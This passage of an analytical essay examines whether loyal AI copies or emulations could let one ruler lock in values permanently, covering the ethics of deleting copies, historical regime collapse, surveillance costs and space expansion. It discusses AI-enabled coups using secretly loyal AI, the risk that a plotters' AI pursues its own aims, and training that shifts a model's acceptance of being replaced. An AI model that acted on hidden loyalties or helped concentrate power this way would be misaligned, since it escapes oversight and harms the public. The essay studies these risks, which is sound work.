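Storing copies would be better than deleting them, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of some early AIs so that people can compensate them later. If a mind takes up a petabyte, keeping every inspector would require 52 zettabytes of new storage a year, although saving only what changed during the week would need far less. Bradley and Saad ask who would make sure that nobody destroyed the backups. Storage also does very little for an inspector that nobody ever restarts.

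It may be uncertain whether the clerks have interests. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests comparable to a person's would be enough to require a justification, and they make a similar case for advanced successors of today's AI. For the ruler's clerks, a 1 per cent chance would mean an expected 520,000 deletions a year of beings with such interests. Bradley and Saad think the precautions that make a mind safe often wrong it, though they don't conclude that ethical alignment is impossible.

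### Making minds that agree

The ruler could try to avoid these wrongs by building clerks that want to serve and don't mind deletion. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving an AI specific motives is not wrong in general, though some ways of doing it may be. This seems right, since every mind gets its first motives from something it didn't choose, and a designer can't override the wishes of a mind that doesn't exist yet. They add that an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they would avoid making a mind likely to be miserable, even if it approved.

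The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza tested this idea with Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft. Its makers design it to want to dive into the Sun and send back measurements, and it does so joyfully. If making Sun Probe is acceptable, making a clerk that is happy to end its existence on Friday might be too.

Bradley and Saad doubt the comparison helps Emma's makers. Sun Probe has its values from the start, but the company can give Emma hers only through long training that may wrong her. Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves think making Sun Probe would be wrong if its mission were trivial enough, because a mind that gave up its life for so little would lack self-respect. By that standard, it is harder to defend making a mind that dies every week to process tax returns than one that dies once to study the Sun.

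A clerk's consent may not justify the arrangement either. Bostrom and Shulman say that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI is able to consent, but that such consent is not always enough. Suppose only one applicant in a million would accept unpaid work and weekly deletion. The ruler could hire that applicant, make a million copies and announce that the entire civil service had agreed. This would be true, but only because the ruler had copied the one applicant willing to accept those terms.

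The ruler could also train the copies to make the decision the ruler wants. Hao and Ho raised acceptance of an identical replacement from 47 to 95 per cent by training on a set of statements about the word "I", and lowered it to 11 per cent with a different set. If a few hours of training can produce either answer, the answer is weak evidence of whether replacement harms the model.

Paying the inspectors would raise the question of identity again. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today is responsible for what they did last year. The ruler could then pay the inspectors as a group. But an inspector due to be deleted on Friday gains from money spent the following week only if it regards the next copy as itself, or at least cares what happens to that copy.

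### A right to change one's mind

Bradley and Saad argue that Emma should be able to reflect on her values and perhaps change them. Any justification that rests on her willingness to serve is then fragile, because she might stop being willing. Giving the clerks a similar right would seem to threaten the ruler's entire mechanism, which exists to prevent such changes.

The ruler could let clerks change their values and still keep the government's values fixed, provided that the clerks left office first. For example, an inspector could retire on Friday to a private virtual world, where it would be free to read about souls and lose its faith, and a fresh copy would take over its job on Monday. The main drawback would be the computing power needed, since the retired population would grow by 52 million a year and reach 5.2 billion after a century.

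But consent also has to be informed. Suppose nine out of ten retired inspectors decide, after some years of thought, that they should never have served. Monday's inspector would surely want to know this before agreeing to start. If the administration tells the inspector, it may refuse, or begin to doubt the ruler's values on its first morning. If the administration hides this information, the inspector's consent depends on its employer keeping it ignorant. Informed consent therefore requires the kind of information that the ruler keeps from clerks to prevent drift.

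A right to reflect in retirement is therefore compatible with value lock-in. But if copies also had the right to hear what earlier copies concluded, and to refuse to serve because of it, the scheme could end within a week. It would survive only if most retired clerks still approved of it. Their approval would be the ruler's best available defence, because they would have endorsed their own service after years of being free to think. A ruler who feared a different answer could avoid asking them.

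## What ended past regimes, and would copies remove the cause?

Past rulers had to govern through people who could refuse them, and none fixed a country's values for good. *AGI and Lock-in* names four overlapping causes of instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. The paper argues that all four could matter much less in the future, so past instability is weak evidence that stability is impossible. Loyal copies would affect some of these causes far more than others.

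### Foreign armies and foreign comparisons

Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, argues that only military defeat forced the Nazis out, because Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Loyal copies would not have saved him, since more obedience within the regime would not have stopped the Allied armies. They might even have made his position worse by replacing generals who favoured a less aggressive foreign policy than he did.

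Copies might have helped with another weakness. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news because a warning can sound like disloyalty. A copy with no career to protect could report an approaching army without fear. But the ruler could still ignore the report, as Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

Outsiders can also force change without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Loyal copies would have enforced the old policy more thoroughly, but Japan would have been just as exposed to the fleet.

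Foreign countries influenced communist governments largely because senior officials saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Albania did, but it would then struggle to borrow new ideas. Caplan argues that its neighbours would overwhelm it in the long run.

Copies would ease this dilemma. The ruler could send a copy abroad for a year to study steelmaking, have it write a technical report, and then reset it. The reset would erase any doubts the copy had picked up, except those that ended up in the report. But the ruler would still face military competition from neighbouring states. Karnofsky suggests that such competition might end if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack, but neither condition depends on having loyal copies.

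### Inventions that favour new values

The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Some German princes converted, and their courts and armies then served the new faith. If a similar invention spread a rival religion through the ruler's country, the copies in the courts and police would go on enforcing the old one, no matter how many citizens converted. The state's values would therefore stay the same even if the population rejected them.

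New technology can also change which values help their holders to win. Farming gathered people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and egalitarian values probably declined. *AGI and Lock-in* gives two reasons why this might stop happening. An advantage from values decides a contest only if the sides start fairly equal, and a dominant institution's rivals would be far behind. Aligned AI could also adopt useful practices without coming to value them. For example, a copy that valued equality could take orders for years if that served equality in the end.

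This flexibility has a limit. If the ruler's religion forbids lending at interest, the copies can't open a bank, even to serve a religious goal. A rival that allowed banking would keep its advantage.

### Soldiers who refuse

In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after 37 years in power, when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) uses data on 123 authoritarian regimes and their 181 leaders between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, coups accounted for 10 per cent of exits and popular revolts for 24 per cent. Even revolts usually depend on insiders, because once crowds have filled the streets, the security forces typically decide the outcome by refusing to protect the leader or by removing him.

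Loyal copies would make the greatest difference to rebellions. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that a regime's essential supporters start or allow from those that could succeed even if those supporters opposed them. An army of loyal copies would rule out the first kind. Protesters could no longer win by persuading soldiers not to fire, and would need enough force to defeat the army.

Human supporters also change a regime's values while it survives. According to Caplan, many people join a totalitarian party for the economic benefits, and over time its leaders care less about remaking human nature and more about keeping control. A human ruler may have to drop an unpopular religious law to keep the generals happy, but a ruler whose generals wanted only to see that law enforced would not have to.

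But the ruler would acquire new dependencies. If people run the power stations and make the chips, they can go on strike. If copies do this work, a flaw they share could turn them all against the ruler at once, which rarely happens with human soldiers.

### What changed after Stalin and Mao

Stalin ruled until his death in 1953. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Other leading communists removed Khrushchev in 1964 and silenced public discussion of the party's past, but they did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became harder to find. In 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms soon got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping rose to power soon after Mao's death in 1976 and in effect returned farming to private hands.

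Caplan argues that these governments changed course because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their systems had proved unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

*As the Generations Churn*, from The Scholar's Stage, offers the broader explanation that most people form their political outlook by about age 30, so cultures change mainly when people with new ideas replace people with old ones. A contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* writes that a founding dictator eliminates anyone almost as ruthless as himself, which leaves only milder people to succeed him.

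Saved states would deal with both problems. A Politburo that had stored its members in 1950 would never have run short of veterans, and a founder whose ruthless deputies were also loyal would have no reason to kill them.

A change of leader does not determine which way a country will go. *Markets and Marxism* (Daunton, 2023) recounts that Gorbachev loosened the Soviet Communist Party's hold in 1988, which Deng thought disastrous. Deng reformed the economy but kept China's Communist Party in control, and the government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989.

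*AGI and Lock-in* credits Caplan with the view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. In his own chapter, Caplan is more cautious. He warns that there are few cases to learn from, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one. He also thinks new leaders moderated their policies mainly because richer, freer countries existed alongside theirs. On this account, when a ruler died, power passed to people who had already changed their views by comparing their country with others. A ruler who never handed over power would avoid succession, but could still have a change of views.

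### Four more years

Ending ageing might not keep most dictators in power much longer. In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described fitting a Cox proportional hazards model to data on political leaders, to estimate how much age multiplies their chance of losing power at any given time. When he removed the effect of ageing, authoritarian leaders stayed in power on average only four years longer than their usual term of about twelve years.

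New dictators have many enemies, so their risk of losing power starts high. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because they age. Sandberg found that relatively few die at home in bed and that most are brought down by the dangerous people around them. The four-year figure is rough. Sandberg called his work "a little statistical model", and *AGI and Lock-in* still listed its publication as forthcoming in 2023.

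Sandberg and Caplan could both be right, because length of rule and change of ideology are different measures. Suppose ten dictators rule a country in turn. Colleagues overthrow nine of them and continue the same policies. The tenth dies of old age, and his successor abolishes the state religion. Ageing ended only one of the ten reigns but led to all of the ideological change.

The two also focus on different kinds of rulers. Most dictators never become secure enough to grow old in office, but Stalin and Mao did. Among the leaders in *After Putin* who had ruled for at least twenty years, death in office was the most common way to leave power, at 31 per cent. The share was 50 per cent among those aged 65 or over who had concentrated power in their own hands.

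In 2018, Wiblin and Harris reported Caplan's estimate that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia. Over the 65 years since Stalin's death, that implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34 per cent a year. At that rate, he would have only about a 3 per cent chance of ruling for a thousand years, so the stability Caplan estimated is still far from value lock-in.

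Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the danger from colleagues stays the same, but loyal copies would change it. Suppose a ruler takes office with 22 years to live and a constant one-in-sixteen risk of being overthrown each year. The average reign is then about 12 years, or 16 without ageing, which matches his figures. If loyal copies cut the risk of overthrow to a tenth, the average reign is about 21 years with ageing and 160 without. Ending ageing then adds about 139 years instead of four, so ageing matters more when a ruler is safer from rebellion.

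According to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He examines possible explanations, including better medicine and better strategies for holding on to power.

### What a ruler's death changes

Most regimes survive the death of their ruler. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue that death in office, unlike most other changes of leader, creates little opportunity for regime change. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

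| Percentage of cases | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in place a year later | 87 | 43 |
| Regime still in place five years later | 76 | 32 |
| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6 | 32 |

Part of the gap exists because the other ways a ruler can leave include coups and revolts. But the survival rates are high even without the comparison. The people around a dying ruler have usually chosen to support him, and they risk losing their privileges if they fight over the succession. Regimes without a strong party or army to manage the handover collapsed in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for regimes that had one.

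These figures don't contradict Caplan. The study counts a regime as intact if the same group holds power under the same rules. The communist parties kept ruling after Stalin and Mao died, so both regimes count as surviving, even though two of the largest ideological changes of the century followed those deaths.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, come closer to measuring what governments do. They studied 57 cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a leader died of natural causes or in an accident. The timing of these deaths was effectively random, whereas other changes of leader can result from a bad economy. Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed more after these deaths than it usually did in the same country.

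Economic growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders, and the effect seemed larger where the autocrat had faced fewer constraints. A one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy about 35 per cent larger after twenty years. Monetary policy also changed. The evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous. The researchers found no unusual change in wars, though wars may be too rare for such a small sample to show an effect.

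Growth is a poor measure of values, but the study's model shows clearly what a copy would do. The part of the variation in growth that comes from replacing one leader with another is

2θ²σ²(1 − ρ)

where θ is the effect of a leader's quality on growth, σ² is how much leaders vary, and ρ is the correlation between one leader and the next. If a fresh copy of the dead ruler takes over, ρ is 1 and the whole expression is zero. The country would go on as if nobody had died, at least until the copy began to change.

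A ruler who hands over to a copy while still alive could be forced out by it, as has happened with human successors. In 2019, after 29 years in power, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan passed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept control of the country's Security Council. In January 2022 Tokayev took advantage of mass protests to force him out and arrest some of his allies. Most autocrats avoid naming an heir because the heir could build up a following. A saved copy that isn't running can't do that, so the ruler could name it as heir decades in advance, provided that nobody else could start it early.

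### Do states grow old?

States can outlive many rulers, and the oldest may be no more fragile than middle-aged ones. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), a study led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University, applied methods for studying human mortality to the lifespans of premodern states. The sample was 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, but a state's risk of ending rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off, which allowed some states to last for millennia.

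Conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts brought states down, but the researchers suspect that something had already made those states less resilient. They don't yet know what could weaken a state over two hundred years. If the cause was the gradual loss of the founders' aims as officials were replaced, restoring loyal copies from saved versions could prevent it. But loyal copies would not help with exhausted soil or growing inequality unless the ruler's values allowed them to fix the problem.

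Societies that came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process", according to the University of Exeter's account of the study. A state can keep its name and territory while everything its founder cared about disappears. So although some states lasted for thousands of years, the record doesn't show that any set of values did. It also suggests that a government unable to reinvent itself might not reach a great age.

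In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill sees a different pattern in history, "early plasticity, later rigidity". He compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes before it sets. His example is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an age of competing philosophies. By the Song dynasty, he argues, changing the country's ideology had become much harder. He thinks the world is now in a similar age of competition, which advanced AI could end.

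In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Eric Schliesser objects that MacAskill never offers a way to measure how malleable a society is, and elsewhere in the book describes modern culture as homogeneous. The Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, and Renaissance Italy was also inventive, divided and often at war. Schliesser suggests that the absence of an empire helps many values to flourish, so China may have become more rigid because it was united rather than because its culture had aged. Information technology also does not always narrow the range of ideas, since writing preserved old doctrines but also led to a great many new ones.

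These objections weaken the claim that societies naturally become more rigid over time. They are much weaker against the argument that loyal copies could lock in values, because that argument relies on a mechanism no earlier society had. They also fit Caplan's view that a world of many states protects against permanent tyranny.

Schliesser also objects that the third premise of *AGI and Lock-in* is utopian, because it has most of the world's great powers agreeing to set up one institution. The paper claims only that such an institution would last if they did agree, so his objection is to the likelihood of lock-in, not its possibility.

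### Rulers without human supporters

Every ruler in these studies needed human supporters, but the data can still suggest how much longer rulers would last if copies removed the causes of exit they affect most. Death, revolts and coups account for 65 per cent of the exits of long-serving leaders in *After Putin*. If copies eliminated all three and the risk from everything else stayed the same, these leaders would rule for about 2.9 times as long from that point on, since other causes would still end their rule. Even removing 99 per cent of the total risk would only make their remaining rule a hundred times as long, turning twenty more years into two thousand.

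This calculation may underestimate the ruler's chances, because the remaining causes would probably weaken too. Some of them, such as civil wars, also depend on people changing sides. A government that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies, and no past state has been in that position.

Estimates based on past regimes may also overstate how long rule by copies would last. Coups, invasions and deaths ended most past governments within decades or centuries, so slower problems had little time to appear. If minds grow rigid after centuries of experience, as Hanson expects, no historical record could show it, because no official has served that long.

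## Could one principal gain that much power, and would they use it this way?

Loyal copies could stop a ruler's officials from changing sides, but a neighbour with a stronger army could still remove both the ruler and the copies. To fix values for everyone, a principal would first have to become a dominant institution. The principal might do this by having copies work for less money than anyone else, by gaining a lead in AI, or by replacing a powerful state's staff with copies to seize control of it.

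### Winning on price

Shulman argues that ordinary competition could put superorganisms in charge. As long as a skilled emulation earns more than its computer costs to rent, employers will make more copies, until wages fall to the price of the hardware. At that point, even slightly less productive minds can't cover their rent. Suppose a self-interested clerk does $1.00 of work an hour, while a clerk that accepts deletion, and so always starts fresh and rested, does $1.10. Employers using the more productive clerk can bid the rent up to almost $1.10 an hour, which is more than the self-interested clerk's work is worth.

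A superorganism would also find it easier to profit from its inventions. If a company trains an unusually productive mind and pirates copy it freely, wages for that kind of work collapse and the company never recovers its costs. Copies that shared the superorganism's aims would not multiply without permission, so it could charge high prices and spend the profits on further improvements.

Governments could ban such workforces, but Shulman thinks a ban would be hard to keep. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon be strong enough to disarm the others, and that risk would give the others good reason to drop their bans.

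Hanson sees no reason for copies of one mind to spread from a few jobs to a whole civilisation. Shulman himself argues that intense competition rewards any change that makes minds more productive, even if it risks insanity or a shift in values. A ruler whose testers reject such changes will lose ground to one whose testers accept them. The superorganism that wins might therefore have given up the values its founder wanted to protect.

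### From a lead in AI to a lead in everything

Newly designed AI could supply a similar workforce without emulation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes a powerful model that its developer could run as millions of copies, each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this scale matches the computing clusters that companies expect to have by about 2027. Karnofsky says that if such copies did scientific research, including AI research, a lead of a few months could be worth the equivalent of several centuries of progress.

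The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose two powers grow at the same rate and one is six months ahead. The leader's economy is always about 1.4 times as large if both economies double every year, and 64 times as large if they double every month. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the gap keeps widening until growth slows. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects growth to accelerate in this way, and so expects one country or group of allies to become far more powerful than all others.

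Six months is a realistic lead. *Data Insights*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. But the same figure shows that rivals currently catch up quickly. Amodei also notes that fast-thinking copies may have to wait for physical processes. Even a brilliant design for a missile defence system doesn't protect anyone until factories have built the system, and in the meantime rivals can steal the design or threaten to use the weapons they already have.

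No single company controls most of the hardware either. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The leading laboratories did not use most of it, though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could change this within a few years. The gap between countries may be wider. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of the largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Two sites are weak evidence about two countries, but the comparison suggests that a country could build a lead more easily than a company could.

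But a country or an alliance is not a single principal. For one person's values to win, that person would also have to take control of the country.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this danger in 2025. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, says the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. They are concerned that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking would make a coup easier if it was openly loyal to one leader, had secret loyalties that were hard to detect, or was available to only a few people.

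In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups...*, Davidson describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. All three work because the plotters no longer need many soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.

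That cooperation is still necessary today and would remain so through much of the changeover. A leader who began replacing generals with loyal AI would need the remaining generals to allow it. Inspectors could check the AI for secret loyalties, and legislators could require military AI to obey the law rather than a named person. The plotters would also have to trust their AI completely at the moment they removed the people who could check it. If it had aims of its own, their coup might serve those aims instead of theirs.

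The companies that supply AI can refuse too. WBUR (2026) reported that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly attacked Anthropic because it would not allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance. The military still used the company's AI in a major operation in the Middle East. The government later declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

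AI companies that refuse a government's demands may not be able to hold out for long. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), points out that governments can put pressure on an AI company through power-plant permits, competition law and contracts with its partners. He also expects open-weight models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, when the government would no longer need the company's consent. Patel would rather AI had its own firm moral sense, so that it could refuse an order as the East German border guards did in 1989. He admits that this leaves open who decides which convictions the AI should have.

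Seizing a state seems the most plausible of the three routes for a single principal, since the other two mostly explain how an economy or a country gets ahead. But a seized state still has foreign rivals, so the ruler's country would also need to be ahead of them.

### A watcher for every resident

Suppose the ruler has both. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme form of control, which it says is more than necessary: assigning one loyal AI of human ability to watch each resident at all times. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Together they could perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain.

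The price has fallen only a little since then. About two and a half of the newer H100 chips do the work of eight A100s. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the rental price of an H100 as $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, so a watcher would cost about $7.40 an hour, or $65,000 a year. The even newer B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100 but rents for $9.52 an hour, so it is worse value. Watching all 8.2 billion people would cost about $530 trillion a year, more than four times the world's economic output.

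*AGI and Lock-in* reports that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a watcher would now cost between $1 and $5 an hour. Prices were within that range until demand for AI exceeded the supply of chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. If the historical rates resumed, the cost of watching everyone would fall to 1 per cent of today's world output in 11 to 34 years. A ruler who owned the chip factories would also pay only the cost of production.

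Not enough chips exist yet to run a watcher for every person, at any price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips sold by the start of 2026 had the computing power of just over 15 million H100s. That is enough for six million watchers, or one for every 1,400 people. Epoch's more recent figures show that the computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months. If the total grew that fast, it could supply a watcher for everyone after about eight years, as long as nobody used the chips for anything else. But the 20 billion H100s required would need about four times as much electricity as the world now generates, so the chips would have to become much more efficient.

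Cheaper chips would help less with watching digital residents, because the residents and their watchers would become cheaper to run at the same rate. A watcher that thinks as fast as the mind it follows needs about as much computing power as that mind. One-for-one surveillance would therefore take roughly half of all the computing power in a fully digital country, whatever the price of chips. The ruler could save most of that computing power by controlling the computers the residents run on and inspecting only what looks suspicious.

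The same approach would work for people. Patel calculates the cost of having AI examine one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million security cameras in the United States. At 1,000 tokens (the units of data a model processes) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year, or $90 per resident. If the system flagged one resident in a thousand for a full-time watcher, that would add about $22 billion. The total would be well under 1 per cent of American output at 2026 prices, and Patel expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year.

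That system would miss a conspiracy that no camera recorded, and a model that can describe a street may not recognise a plot in the footage. Patel adds that the American government can already obtain, without a warrant, much of the data that people give to banks, phone companies and email providers. Until now, the government has lacked the staff to read it all.

### Weapons and departures

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution would have to control who has access to military power and who can leave its territory, and perhaps the spread of some ideas. It may not need to know everything its residents do.

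A rival army would be the easiest threat to spot, because it would have to be enormous to challenge an institution with a huge military advantage. A weapon of mass destruction is easier to hide, but the institution would have copies of everything important on every continent, so attackers would have to destroy almost the whole world. Preventing that might take extensive surveillance. The paper points out that any civilisation that wants to survive has to deal with the same threat, so lock-in adds little to the effort required.

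Ideas would matter less to such a regime than they do to a human dictator. If the army and the police are truly loyal, citizens can think what they like without endangering the regime. The exceptions are ideas that could change the copies, such as the argument about souls, and inventions that would outclass them, such as a better kind of AI.

Departures from the solar system would be the hardest to police. Anyone who reached another star could build a civilisation there and eventually return with a fleet. MacAskill notes that, by one estimate, minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. A single spacecraft would need only a very small fraction of that energy, and it could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base.

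The ruler could not easily catch a spacecraft that got away. If it travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light and pursuers left ten years later at 99.9 per cent, they would need about 1,100 years to overtake it. By then the spacecraft could have stopped at any star along the way. Escapes would remain a danger to the ruler until the ruler's own expeditions held all the territory that a fugitive could reach.

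### Three kinds of future

Karnofsky divides the possible long-run futures into three kinds. In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition can make whatever it likes permanent, and chooses to do so. In "predictable competitive dynamics", societies keep fighting or threatening one another, and the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive minds end up filling most of the galaxy. In "true dynamism", people remain free and the future stays unpredictable, perhaps because they deliberately set up protections against the other two outcomes.

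A ruler who had achieved discretionary lock-in could still lose it to hackers. *AGI and Lock-in* identifies cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could defend itself. An attack that would cause only local trouble if power were dispersed might cause worldwide trouble if it were centralised. Any weakness in the ruler's saved state would also be present in every copy. Hackers who took command of the copies could use the same system to make their own values permanent, but if they only disabled it, competition between societies would return.

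Several principals might also keep a balance of power by dividing up the galaxy, and Shulman describes how copies might enforce a treaty between them. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside a program that both sides could examine, and both would see everything its sensors recorded. Any inspector could raise the alarm. The teams' messages would be short and public so that they couldn't hide codes, and regular resets would erase any military secrets the inspectors had learned. If every power joined, the arrangement would amount to a world government, but it would enforce a compromise rather than one principal's values.

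A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objected that immortal rulers with conflicting values might fight forever. Natural selection would then continue among them, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection if conquest remains possible. But if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill thinks plausible, selection by war would stop, and each power could keep whatever it held at the start. How people first divided up the stars, whether by auction, treaty or first arrival, would then matter for as long as the owners lasted.

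Strong defences would therefore help the ruler keep existing territory but prevent conquest of anyone else's. A hundred stable powers could still produce value lock-in, but no single principal would have chosen the outcome.

Aliens are a more distant limit on lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a model by Cook (2022) in which the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. Either date would rule out permanent lock-in, but a billion years is far longer than the millions of years that count as lock-in. An institution that held its own cluster of galaxies for about 150 billion years might never meet anyone, because the expansion of space would by then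 have put almost all other galaxies out of reach.

### Who would choose permanence

Rulers have often tried hard to eliminate rival beliefs. MacAskill's examples include Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. People who merely enjoy power would also have more reason to hold on to it if they could live indefinitely. And people who fear an opposing ideology, as a liberal might fear fascism or a fascist might fear communism, might consider it reckless to leave any chance that it could someday prevail.

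The economic cost of permanence could also become small. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if AI made everyone extremely rich, citizens would hardly notice the growth they gave up for stability. Getting different groups to agree is a much bigger obstacle than that cost, according to the paper. Karnofsky adds that governments might lose interest in further change once there was little left to improve.

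Most of these motives are reasons to stay in power, not reasons to fix values. A ruler who enjoys governing needs only copies that obey current orders. Only a ruler who distrusts their own future judgement would build an administration that enforced the saved values against their own later orders. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that almost nobody might be willing to create an institution whose goal they could never change. Good reasons for stability, such as protecting people's rights, also don't require preserving every opinion of a single person.

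However, a ruler could fix values without giving up any power. MacAskill expects that people will be able to edit their own beliefs, and imagines a zealot who chooses to be unshakeably certain that a religion is true. If the ruler did this, their orders about the religion would never change, and copies that simply obeyed would enforce it forever. Followers might make the same edit to prove their loyalty. A believer who considers doubt a sin might do so gladly, and would need to be completely convinced only for the moment it took to choose the edit.

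### Does every society get stuck eventually?

Even if few people want to lock in their values permanently, a society may last long enough to produce one who does. If a society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, the chance that it has done so after t years is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and approaches 100 per cent as t grows.

The conclusion depends on how the yearly chance changes over time. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks by 1 per cent of its value each year as safeguards improve, the chances for all future years add up to 10 per cent, so the probability of ever entering a permanent state stays below that. In an intermediate case, the yearly chance falls more and more slowly, halving after 100 years and reaching a tenth of its starting value after 900. The table shows the probability of having entered a permanent state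 in each case.

| Years | Constant 0.1% a year | Falls more and more slowly | Shrinks by 1% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 60% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 80% | 9.5% |

So a society that keeps reducing the risk must also do so quickly enough for the total to stay small, and must never let the risk rise again. Defenders of the argument reply, as before, that a society able to guarantee this has already made something about itself permanent.

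The reply is sound, but it doesn't fully support the ruler's case, because a society could enter a different permanent state first. Extinction is permanent, and a secure democracy or a galaxy divided among a thousand powers might be too. If rule by one principal's copies accounts for a tenth of the yearly chance of entering a permanent state, it is the eventual outcome in only a tenth of cases, however long anyone waits. The argument also assumes that a society can never escape rule by the copies once it begins, which the doubts about learning, loyalty and hacking call into question.

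Digital minds could make this happen much sooner. Karnofsky notes that societies of fast-running minds could live through a great deal of history before the end of this century. If the minds ran at a thousand times human speed, and there was a 0.1 per cent chance of this happening in each year they experienced, the cumulative probability would reach 63 per cent after one calendar year.

### What the estimates measure

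MacAskill gives the most relevant estimate. He thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average, so his figure is not a one-in-three chance of lock-in.

Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and today the odds are even. If this century had a one-in-three chance of settling which it will be, and otherwise left the odds unchanged, the expected variance would fall by a third. It would fall just as much if the century were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other.

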